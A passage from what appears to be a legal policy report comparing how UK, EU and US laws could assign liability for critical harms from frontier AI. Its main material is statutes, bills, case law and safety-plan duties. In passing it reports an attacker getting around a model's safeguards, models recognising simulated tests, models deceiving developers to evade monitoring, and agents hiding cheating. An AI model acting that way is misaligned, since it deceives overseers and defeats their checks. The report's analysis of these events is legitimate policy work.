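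Much would depend on how courts interpreted "exceptional". Nobody can fully explain why a frontier model produced a particular output, so the evidential difficulty is normal for AI even though it is exceptional among products generally. A court that compared AI only with other AI might rarely apply either remedy. A better test would be whether the claimant could realistically have proved the case with the records and expert help available.

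#### Damage, defences and timing

The Law Commission would also add compensation for destroyed or corrupted data and for property used both privately and professionally, and would create a new framework for psychiatric harm. It would keep the existing defences but adapt them to digital products. A substantial modification by the producer would restart the ten-year long-stop, and claimants would have up to 25 years for latent harm, which takes a long time to appear.

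The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government would then have to accept the recommendations and Parliament would have to legislate, so the law is unlikely to change before 2028. The 1987 Act did not apply to products supplied before it came into force, and if a new statute followed the same approach, models that developers have already supplied would stay under the old rules.

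### The EU directive and Northern Ireland

The European Union has already replaced the 1985 directive with a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which expressly includes software. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product liability update for consumer products in the EU* confirms that this covers AI systems, including those accessed through the cloud. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* predicts that European courts will see claims like those American users have brought over harm from chatbots. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some open-weight models.

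A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. As Harland and Taylor-Onion explain in *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, the directive also requires courts to presume a defect if the producer fails to make the required disclosure, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions.

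The disclosure rules would make less difference in England than in many EU countries, because English courts already require each side to hand over relevant documents. The automatic presumption against a producer that withholds them would be a bigger change.

| | 1987 Act | Law Commission's main proposals | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | Probably not a product | Product | Product |
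| Help with proving a defect | No special presumption | Presumption and risk-sharing in exceptional cases | Several presumptions |
| Lost or corrupted data | Not covered as such | Covered | Covered unless used professionally |
| Property used only for business | Excluded | No change listed | Excluded |
| Pure economic loss | Excluded | No change listed | Excluded |
| Development risks defence | Yes | Yes, updated | Yes, unless a country opts out |
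| Long-stop | 10 years | 25 years for latent harm | 25 years for latent injury |

Freshfields notes that a manufacturer can remain liable under the directive while it still controls the product. A developer that updates its model therefore cannot avoid liability just by showing that the defect appeared after the original release. Weightmans notes that the directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and removes the minimum value for property claims.

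EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law (Amos-Stone, 2026, *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?*). It applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. It does not apply in England and Wales, but CMS expects it to apply in Northern Ireland. The Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on Northern Ireland, keeps many EU rules on goods in force there, including the 1985 directive, and generally extends to their replacements. A directive does not normally create obligations between private parties by itself, so claimants would also need domestic legislation implementing it. With that legislation in place, a person in Belfast injured by a hosted model could bring a strict liability claim that a person in Liverpool could not.

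### What would change for critical harm

The proposals would make the biggest difference to people who are killed or injured. After the attack on the crowd, the hardest thing for the victims to prove in negligence was that the developer owed strangers a duty of care. Under the Act they would not have to prove a duty, and the developer could be liable for the full £575 million, with no cap.

The victims would still have to show that the model was defective. The developer would argue that a general-purpose model is like a knife, which is not defective just because somebody can use it to stab people. The victims would reply that people are entitled to expect a model not to help a stranger plan a massacre, especially if its developer advertised its safeguards. The attacker needed three weeks to get around those safeguards, which would help the developer. His crime might not break the chain of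 causation if the defect was the failure to resist this kind of misuse. The claim would therefore be uncertain, but considerably stronger than the one in negligence.

The new framework for psychiatric harm could also add many claimants. In Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police (1992), the House of Lords rejected claims by relatives who had developed psychiatric illnesses after the Hillsborough football disaster, in some cases because they had watched it on television. An attack that thousands of people saw online would raise the same question of whether remote viewers can claim, but for more people.

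The proposals would leave liability for large financial losses mostly unchanged. The Law Commission's list of main proposals does not include compensation for pure economic loss or for property used only for business, and its proposal on mixed-use property would be largely unnecessary if the Commission intended to cover all business property. Both exclusions therefore seem likely to remain, although the list does not expressly confirm this. The supermarkets that lost £250 million would recover nothing under the reformed Act.

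The hacked company in Manchester might do slightly better. It could claim for the business records the agent deleted if the new right to compensation for data covered them, but not if the UK copied the EU's exception for professional data. Neither version would compensate it for private code that an agent copied and left intact. The government has separately promised to consult in 2027 on liability for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

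The exclusions would also produce odd results for property damage. Suppose a faulty model that controls home batteries starts fires that destroy 5,000 houses worth £200,000 each. Owners who lived in their houses could claim for them under the Act, for a total of £1 billion if every house was owner-occupied. Landlords could not claim, because the Act covers damage only to property that the claimant intended mainly for his or her own private use. If the same fault destroyed a factory worth £1 billion, its owner would have no claim under the Act and would have to prove negligence.

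## UK statutes that already make the defendant prove it took care

Under the 1987 Act, taking care is no defence for a producer, while in ordinary negligence the victim must prove carelessness. Several UK statutes fall between the two, letting the defendant escape liability, or a criminal conviction, by proving that it took care. Defendants usually try to prove this with a written plan and records showing that staff followed it. A clause that let a frontier AI developer rely on its safety plan would work in much the same way. The most developed case law on the existing defences comes from claims about potholes.

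### How the defence works for roads

Highway authorities in England and Wales, which are mostly councils, have a strict duty to maintain public roads. For centuries, an injured traveller could not sue over a mere failure to repair (Goudie, 2013, *Highways*). In 1961 Parliament passed a law allowing such claims but giving authorities a defence, which is now in section 58 of the Highways Act 1980.

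The claimant must prove that the road was dangerous, that a failure to maintain it created the danger, and that the danger caused the injury. The authority then has a defence if it proves that it did everything reasonable in the circumstances to make that part of the road safe. The court must consider, among other things, how much traffic the road carries, what standard of maintenance suits it, and whether the authority should have known about the danger. Hiring a competent contractor is irrelevant unless the authority also proves that it gave the contractor proper instructions and that the contractor followed them. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could not have defended a claim about its hacking tests just by showing that Irregular had expertise.

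In Goodes v East Sussex (2000), Lord Clyde reasoned that the highway authority should have to prove what care it took because the injured person knows only that the road was defective. The argument is at least as strong for AI, since victims know even less about how a developer tested its model than road users know about how an authority maintains its roads.

The burden of proof made a difference in the Court of Appeal case *Day v Suffolk County Council & Ors* (2007). Douglas Day drove into a large pothole on a country lane, which set off an airbag and damaged his hearing. The council inspected the lane every six months, and the trial judge accepted that this was often enough. But the inspector had last checked it while driving at about 25 miles an hour, and the council had no official guidance or expert evidence to show that this was slow enough. The judge was not satisfied that the speed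 was adequate, and found that the pothole had probably been there during that inspection. Day won, although his own driving reduced his damages by 40 per cent.

### Inspection plans in court

An authority usually begins its defence with an inspection plan, which sets how often staff check each type of road and how bad a defect must be before they repair it.

Derby City Council won *Harrison v Derby* (2008) by following its inspection plan. A woman had tripped where the roof of a cellar under the pavement had partly collapsed, three months after an inspector found nothing wrong. The trial judge thought the council should have checked pavements above cellars every month or two, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. BLG's *What to watch out for on the pavement* reports evidence that more than 4,000 potholes a year needed repair and only five of them were over cellars. A separate inspection system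 for so few defects would have been disproportionate. The court also stressed that the "collapse" had produced only a dip in the pavement. It might well have expected more frequent checks if people had been likely to fall into the cellars. A developer therefore could not rely on *Harrison* to ignore a rare risk of mass casualties.

Kent County Council successfully defended its repair plan in Sammut v Kent (2026). A woman walking her dog on a road without a pavement tripped in a pothole 30 to 40 millimetres deep. The council repaired road defects when they reached 50 millimetres and pavement defects when they reached 20, and she argued that it should have used the pavement limit where people had to walk in the road. Weightmans, whose lawyers acted for the council, reports in *Pedestrians on the carriageway* that the trial judge found the council's approach reasonable because there was no evidence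 of earlier problems for pedestrians. The High Court dismissed her appeal.

An authority with a good inspection plan must still prove that it carried out the plan. In the Court of Appeal's *Demetrios Karpasitis v Hertfordshire County Council* (2025), a cyclist broke a bone in his neck when he rode into a hole in a grass verge. The council's plan required an inspection on foot every six months. Its inspector stated in writing that he had walked the path about two months before the accident, which would have taken around ten minutes. GPS data showed that his vehicle had stopped only once on the journey, for three minutes. His report was also identical to the one from six months earlier, apart from the date and some reference numbers. The court concluded that the inspection had not happened, so the defence failed, even though burrowing rodents might have caused the hole.

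However, breaking the plan does not always defeat the defence. In Williams v Knowsley, the council had missed the annual inspections its policy required, but an inspector had checked the pavement, more or less by chance, seven weeks before the claimant tripped. The court found that the defect had probably not been there at the time. Deka Chambers' *Highway Inspections* (2023) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the defence and described section 58 as equivalent to "a plea in negligence with a burden of proof reversed". The council had to show only that it had taken proper care of that piece of pavement, not that it had a good system for the whole borough.

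#### Plans that were not good enough

In Crawley v Barnsley, the council lost even though its staff had followed their system. On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, a member of the public phoned to report deep potholes. Outside working hours, the council sent only certain reports from the emergency services to its standby team, so nobody looked at the message until Monday. On Saturday, a jogger stepped into one of the potholes and injured his ankle. The Law Gazette (2017) reports that two of the three appeal judges rejected the defence because the system had a "built-in flaw": nobody with the right skills would assess a serious report from the public until the next working day. A developer whose safety plan left users' reports of dangerous behaviour unread over a weekend would have the same flaw in its system.

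A plan can also be too general. In *Jacobs v Hampshire County Council* (1984), the council had based its inspections on the type of area and the likely use of the road. It should also have considered the road's design, because water could easily get in where the tarmac met cobbles at the edge. Similarly, if a known weakness in a model caused harm, a developer that ran the same tests on every model would need to explain why it had not tested for that weakness.

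The clearest case on a plan that departed from national guidance is a 2013 appeal. St John's Chambers, whose barristers acted for the driver, describes it in *Devon County Council v TR* (2018). His Land Rover dropped into a rut at the edge of a road and hit some trees, leaving one passenger paralysed in all four limbs. The driver settled his passengers' claims for £4.25 million plus £275,000 a year for life, and wanted the council to contribute. The council inspected roads of this kind every six months, but a national code of practice recommended monthly inspections. The trial judge held this against the council because it had not properly justified the difference.

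The Court of Appeal held that this gave the code too much weight. The code was evidence of good practice, and an authority could depart from it without first writing down its reasons. Several other councils also inspected such roads every six months, which the court treated as evidence of reasonable care under the *Bolam* principle. This helps AI developers because it suggests that *Bolam* is not confined to traditional professions such as medicine. Devon still lost, because this road developed defects so regularly that it needed more frequent inspections, as the council's own reports showed. The driver bore half the blame for failing to notice the rut.

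#### Lack of money

In Wilkinson v City of York Council (2011), a cyclist fell when her front wheel hit a pothole. The council had inspected the road ten months earlier under its policy of annual inspections, while the national code suggested one every three months. Wake, a solicitor writing in Local Government Lawyer, reports that the council blamed limited staff and money for the longer interval, which it had not based on any assessment of risk. A judge on the first appeal accepted that explanation, but the Court of Appeal did not. Lord Justice Toulson held that section 58 requires "an objective judgment based on risk". The section does not protect an authority that leaves a road unsafe because it prefers to spend the money elsewhere.

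*Wilkinson* is still the law. In *Sammut*, the High Court held that the trial judge was wrong to mention the resources needed to inspect similar roads to pavement standards, although the error did not change the result.

Authorities need not take every possible precaution. The court in *Harrison* refused to require extra inspections that were out of proportion to the risk. A court can therefore consider the cost of a precaution when deciding what was reasonable, but a defendant's lack of money cannot excuse it from taking reasonable precautions. If courts applied the same rule to AI, a start-up could not skip a necessary test because its investors were impatient, and a large developer would have an even weaker excuse if it skipped one to release its model before a competitor.

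### If care would have made no difference

In Griffiths v Liverpool Corporation (1966), Lord Justice Diplock held that an authority which had not taken reasonable care could not defend itself by arguing that a proper inspection might not have prevented the accident. Nobody could tell when the paving stone had become dangerous, so nobody knew whether regular inspections would have found the problem.

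Lawyers disagree about whether causation matters under section 58. Pennock, who represented the cyclist in *Wilkinson*, argues in *Wilkinson lives on in Crawley* that it does not. On his view, a council that should have inspected a road every month but did so every three months loses its defence, even if it last inspected the road a week before the accident. *Crawley* gives him some support, but *Williams* supports the opposite view. In *Day*, Lord Justice Pill thought that a claim would fail if the pothole had appeared only the day before the accident, but the other two judges left the question open.

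The decisions are easiest to reconcile if an authority has a defence when it proves that reasonable care would not have prevented the accident, but not when it shows only that care might not have prevented it. Suppose the developer in the water example admits that it skipped the pre-release test, and nobody can tell whether the test would have revealed the fault. The 150 injured people would lose in ordinary negligence because they could not prove that the missing test caused their injuries, but they would win under a clause that followed *Griffiths* because the developer could not prove that the test would have made no difference.

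### How often authorities succeed

Pothole claims are common, but there are no good figures on how often the section 58 defence succeeds in court. The RAC's *Council pothole claims rise by 90% in three years* counted 53,015 claims against 177 councils in 2024. Councils that supplied payment figures paid about 26 per cent of their claims, at an average of £390. BBC research reported in Auto Express' *Councils reject 75% of pothole claims, but still fork out millions* found a similar rate, 24 per cent, over the five years to March 2025. Most of these drivers never went to court, and a council can reject a claim for reasons other than section 58, such as the pothole being too small to be dangerous. Still, the figures show that most claimants can go uncompensated even when the law puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

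### False statements before a contract

Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 reverses the burden of proof for careless statements. If one party persuades another to make a contract with it by making a false statement, and the other party loses money as a result, the first must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, up to the time of the contract.

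In *Howard Marine and Dredging Co. Ltd v A. Ogden & Sons (Excavations)* (1977), decided by the Court of Appeal, a company overstated how much its barges could carry because it relied on a wrong figure in Lloyd's Register, a respected directory of ships. The company failed to prove it had reasonable grounds for its statement because the correct figure was in documents it already had, as e-lawresources' *Howard Marine v Ogden [1978] QB 574* explains. By contrast, the Estates Gazette reports a case in which the seller of a damp house succeeded because she had taken independent advice about the problem and its likely cost.

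The rule already applies to what AI developers tell their British customers, if English law governs the claim. Suppose a developer cites a public benchmark to tell a hospital group that its model almost never gives dangerous advice about drug doses, when its own unpublished tests show frequent mistakes. Relying on the benchmark would be no better a defence than relying on Lloyd's Register. Irish law, which governs many of these contracts, has a nearly identical rule. But section 2(1) only helps people who made a contract with the developer, so the hospital's patients could not use it.

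### Criminal offences

Parliament has also made companies accused of some crimes prove that they took care. The company must prove this on the balance of probabilities, while the prosecution must prove the rest of the case beyond reasonable doubt.

| Offence | Prosecutor proves | Company's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the general safety duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | The company's work exposed people to a risk | It was not reasonably practicable to do more (section 40) |
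| Failure to prevent bribery, Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Somebody acting for the company bribed another person to benefit its business | It had adequate procedures to prevent bribery |
| Failure to prevent fraud, Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 | An employee or other associate committed fraud to benefit a large company or its clients | It had reasonable prevention procedures, or it was reasonable to have none |

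The safety offence is the hardest to defend. R v Chargot (2008) concerned a farm worker who died when his dumper truck tipped over. The House of Lords held that prosecutors did not have to identify exactly what the employer had done wrong, because the accident was itself evidence of a risk. The employer then has to show that it could not reasonably have done more, and courts expect it to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Official safety codes also carry more weight than the code on roads. If an employer ignored a relevant provision of an approved code, section 17 of the 1974 Act requires it to show that it complied with the law in some other way.

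In recent years the Health and Safety Executive, the main regulator, has won convictions in more than 90 per cent of its completed prosecutions. This rate is weak evidence about the defence, because many companies plead guilty and the regulator can choose its strongest cases.

The Ministry of Justice's 2011 guidance on bribery describes six principles. Procedures should be proportionate to the company's risks, senior managers should be committed to them, and the company should assess its risks, check the people it deals with, train its staff, and monitor and review the results. The Home Office's 2024 guidance on fraud uses nearly the same principles. It also warns that following the guidance may not be enough if a company has ignored a risk specific to its business, and that it will rarely be reasonable to have done no risk assessment.

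Companies have seldom put the bribery defence to a jury. The best-known attempt was in 2018, by Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees. Its former managing director had paid bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. The company argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate procedures, that its policies already required honesty, and that its new management had stopped a final payment and reported the bribes. The jury convicted the company, which had no specific anti-bribery policy and little evidence that it had trained staff about the 2010 Act. Other companies have pleaded guilty or made deals with prosecutors, so there is little case law on what counts as "adequate". The fraud offence came into force only in September 2025.

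These defences depend on whether a company had adequate procedures in place, so they might succeed even if a determined employee got around them. Under section 58, a good system for the whole network is not enough if the authority failed to take care of the road where the accident happened. Developers would therefore want a safety-plan clause closer to the criminal model, while victims would want one closer to section 58. The criminal offences also lead mainly to fines. Since 2013, an injured worker has normally had to prove negligence even if the employer broke safety regulations.

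### From inspection plans to safety plans

A developer could do much of what has persuaded judges in these cases. It could base each test on the risks of the particular model, record why it chose the test, and give somebody the authority to act on bad results. Its best evidence would be automatic logs of when each test ran and the result, since nobody writes those for a court case. They would also reveal whether a developer had copied an old safety report without repeating the tests, much as the GPS data revealed the missing inspection in Hertfordshire.

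A developer would find it much harder to prove that the plan itself was adequate. Derby could show that only five of its 4,000 annual potholes were over cellars. In the Devon case, the Court of Appeal thought that using the same inspection interval for years without avoidable accidents was itself some evidence of care. Frontier AI developers have no such history for mass-casualty events, and the absence of a disaster with last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable one. Test results only partly make up for this. Even 10,000 independent tests without a failure are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million similar requests.

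Inspecting a model is also less reliable than inspecting a road. An inspector can measure a pothole, and a road usually changes slowly between visits. A model may behave differently after an update or when a customer connects it to new software, and some of Anthropic's models have recognised that a test was simulated.

Roads also have settled standards that AI lacks. A judge can compare a council's inspection interval with a national code and with the practice of many other councils. No code sets how many days experts should spend trying to get around a model's safeguards before its release, and only a few companies could give evidence of what is normal. In an ordinary negligence claim, that uncertainty often helps the developer, because victims struggle to prove that the developer fell below a standard nobody has set, but the same uncertainty would help the victims under a clause like section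 58. Suffolk lost in *Day* partly because it could not show that 25 miles an hour was slow enough, and a developer would have to defend many more such decisions.

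## California's SB 1047 and the disclosure laws that followed

No UK statute sets a duty of care specifically for frontier AI, but California nearly enacted one in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by state senator Scott Wiener, defined critical harm and would have required developers to take reasonable care and have a safety plan. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws that require a safety plan but don't impose the duty of care.

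### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million in computing power. "Critical harm" meant any of the following, if a model caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
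- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The attack on the crowd would clearly have counted as critical harm if the attacker had used a chemical weapon with the model's help. If he had used a lorry, it could have counted only under the last category.

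Developers had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to write a safety plan before training began. The plan had to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of care if carried out successfully, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had done so. It also had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests allowed for later changes to the model (such as someone removing its safeguards), and when the developer would shut the model down.

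SB 1047 would have required developers to follow the plan as written, review it every year and publish a redacted copy. They would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests and, from 2026, pay for an annual independent audit.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". A plan would therefore have been evidence of care, as it is in English negligence law, but would have given the developer no presumption, special defence or immunity. A developer whose plan was worse than its rivals' plans would have been in a weak position, but matching them would not have guaranteed a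 successful defence.

### From "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care

The first version of the bill was much more demanding. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), developers had to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that they could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. They had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury. Developers who could not make one had to meet further conditions, such as being able to shut the model down.

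*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that by June the plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, Wiener replaced this standard with reasonable care. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, says the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then cautiously supported the bill.

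Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend and finds no sign that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but the experts warn that the tests miss some abilities. Under the June version, that doubt might have prevented the plan from giving reasonable assurance. Under the August version, the main question would have been whether a reasonable developer would have done more.

However, the final bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. That clause did not mention care, so read literally, it could have applied to a developer that had tested its model properly and still missed the danger. A court might have avoided that result by judging the risk on what the developer could have known, but the text did not require it to.

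### Who could sue

All three versions gave the power to sue to the state's Attorney General. The first version also told a new agency to draft model jury instructions for claims by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, so its drafters evidently expected private lawsuits. Wiener removed that agency from the bill in August. Drafting jury instructions is not among the three main tasks that Calvin lists as passing to an existing agency.

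The final text neither created nor ruled out a right for victims to sue under the bill. It preserved their existing rights, so they could still have claimed in negligence. The Attorney General could have sought damages, including punitive damages, but the bill did not specify who would receive the compensation.

The Attorney General could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million. The August amendments limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* complained that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before something went wrong. This overstates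 the change, because the final text still allowed penalties for imminent threats and court orders to stop violations.

SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to somebody in exchange for access to the developer's products. OpenAI could not have used its indemnity to make the water company pay a penalty for OpenAI's own violation. A court could have made related companies all liable if they had arranged their corporate structure unreasonably to avoid liability and this would have prevented full recovery.

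### Old duty or new risk

Supporters argued that the bill only restated a duty developers already had. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called reasonable care the default standard in common law and added, "No one ever has to 'prove' anything".

They were right about the standard of care. But the bill would also have let the state enforce that standard without waiting for an injured person to sue. It would have required audits, annual statements of compliance and detailed records of safety work, though developers would not have had to prove their innocence in court.

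The bill would also have settled whether a developer can be liable for a crime committed with its model, which ordinary negligence law leaves open. Californian courts, like English ones, are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. In Brown v USA Taekwondo (2021), athletes sued the US Olympic Committee after their coach sexually abused them. The California Supreme Court held that the committee owed them no duty because it had no special relationship with them or with the coach. A developer sued in negligence could make a similar argument. That argument would have failed in a suit by the Attorney General under SB 1047, because the bill's duty expressly covered models that materially enabled critical harm.

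Opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, feared instead that a court would decide what had been reasonable only after a disaster, when almost any missing precaution looks like a mistake. One reader commenting on Mowshowitz's guide objected that courts could easily stretch the phrase "other grave harms".

The bill's text partly supports this objection. It left "mass casualties" undefined, and even a developer that had followed an excellent plan exactly could not have been certain of winning. The lack of settled testing standards would have added to the uncertainty. But developers already face the same kind of judgement if victims sue them for negligence, and the bill's four considerations offered more guidance than the Civil Code does. Because of the veto, developers avoided the Attorney General's new powers, but they still face the uncertainty.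 A legislature could remove it only by protecting developers that met fixed conditions, as the Illinois bill SB 3444 would.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not criticise the duty of reasonable care.

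The first objection is reasonable, since training cost is an imperfect measure of danger. The objection about basic functions is weaker, because the bill regulated the risk of critical harm from the model as a whole and did not require special safeguards for summarising emails. Rules that focus mainly on where a system is deployed would also miss the attacker in the earlier example, who used an ordinary chatbot.

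Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted clear and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". But he thought regulation should rest on better evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

### What survived

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a 2025 draft as narrower than SB 1047 and said it set no particular standards for safety plans. Legislators weakened the bill further before passing it. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in an earlier version, but the final law does not require them. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the Assembly committee.

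New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed those changes in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026.

All three laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. They also require reports on new models and on serious safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers operate across the country.

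| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for severe harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| General duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
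| Independent audit | Every year | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the safety plan | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Victims' right to sue under the law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None created | None created |
| Victims' existing rights | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The new laws also define incidents more narrowly. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own initiative and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk, but deception during a test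 designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in, although its agents' attempts to hide cheating would weaken the argument.

The most important addition is Illinois's audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements on plans and transparency, which do not include a general duty of care, so a developer could pass by following a weak plan. SB 1047's auditors would also have had to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

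### Private claims and evidence in court

Penalties under these laws go to the state, so victims cannot collect them. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers, but it does not create a similar right for people injured by a model. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue over violations. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* also preserves a developer's right to argue, as it already could in an ordinary lawsuit, that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

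All three laws preserve existing remedies, so injured people can still sue for negligence. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect that kind of person from that kind of injury. The defendant can rebut this presumption. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own plans, victims could argue that skipping a promised test triggers the presumption. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law that only the Attorney General can enforce. No court appears to have decided the point.

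None of the three laws has a special rule on using a published plan as evidence. The ordinary rules therefore apply, and either side could rely on the plan, as in England. In Dillenbeck v City of Los Angeles (1968), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation's own safety rules can be evidence of what reasonable care requires, but are not conclusive.

Incident reports are less accessible because all three laws exempt them from public records requests. That exemption does not by itself stop victims from requesting the developer's copy in a lawsuit. The Illinois audit reports could be especially useful to victims, because an auditor who finds that a developer departed from its plan must describe what happened and explain why.

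The new laws give developers another reason to keep their plans vague, because breaking a specific promise can lead to a penalty. SB 1047 would have discouraged vague plans by making their quality relevant to whether the developer had taken care, and by requiring enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The new laws require developers to cover certain topics, but leave them largely free to decide how much to promise on each.

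## Illinois SB 3444 and other bills that trade disclosure for protection

The new laws in California, New York and Illinois require safety plans but leave victims' existing claims intact. Another Illinois bill, Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have removed most claims over critical harm if the developer had published a plan. A developer with the required documents would have been liable for critical harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and not if it had only been careless.

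### Which disasters the immunity covered

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations or cost over $100 million in computing power. A company whose models all fell below both limits would have remained fully liable.

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by the model with "no meaningful human intervention" that would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a human had done it.

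SB 3444 could protect a developer from liability if an attacker used nerve gas on a crowd, but not from ordinary negligence claims if the attacker drove a lorry into the crowd instead, even if the developer had been equally careless in both cases.

A definition of critical harm usually creates duties, so developers want it to be narrow. SB 3444 used the definition to protect developers from liability, so they would have argued in court that a harm met it. After an accident with an AI agent, the developer would have tried to prove that at least 100 people were seriously injured, that nobody was supervising the agent and that its behaviour would have been criminal in a human. The victims would have tried to show that an employee had approved the agent's actions, which would have taken the harm outside the definition.

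Unlike SB 53, SB 3444 did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer could have tried to reach the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries by adding up those from separate accidents. And because critical harm covered only deaths and serious injuries, people with minor injuries could arguably still have sued for negligence when the bereaved could not.

### A complete plan could be a bad one

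To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The plan needed only a "high-level summary" of seven topics. The right-hand column of this table shows an invented plan that covers all seven.

| Topic the plan had to cover | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| Tests for foreseeable critical harm | Two employees spend a day asking the model dangerous questions |
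| Risk thresholds, and what the developer may do at each | The risk is critical if the model gives full instructions for a weapon in most attempts; the developer may then add a warning |
| Safeguards, and how the developer checks them | Training the model to refuse; the same two employees check the refusals |
| Whether and how outsiders assess the risk | The developer does not use outsiders |
| Cybersecurity, including protection of unreleased weights | Passwords and a locked server room |
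| Monitoring and response, if the developer runs the model itself | Staff read users' complaints once a month |
| How the developer decides that a model needs further assessment | The chief executive decides |

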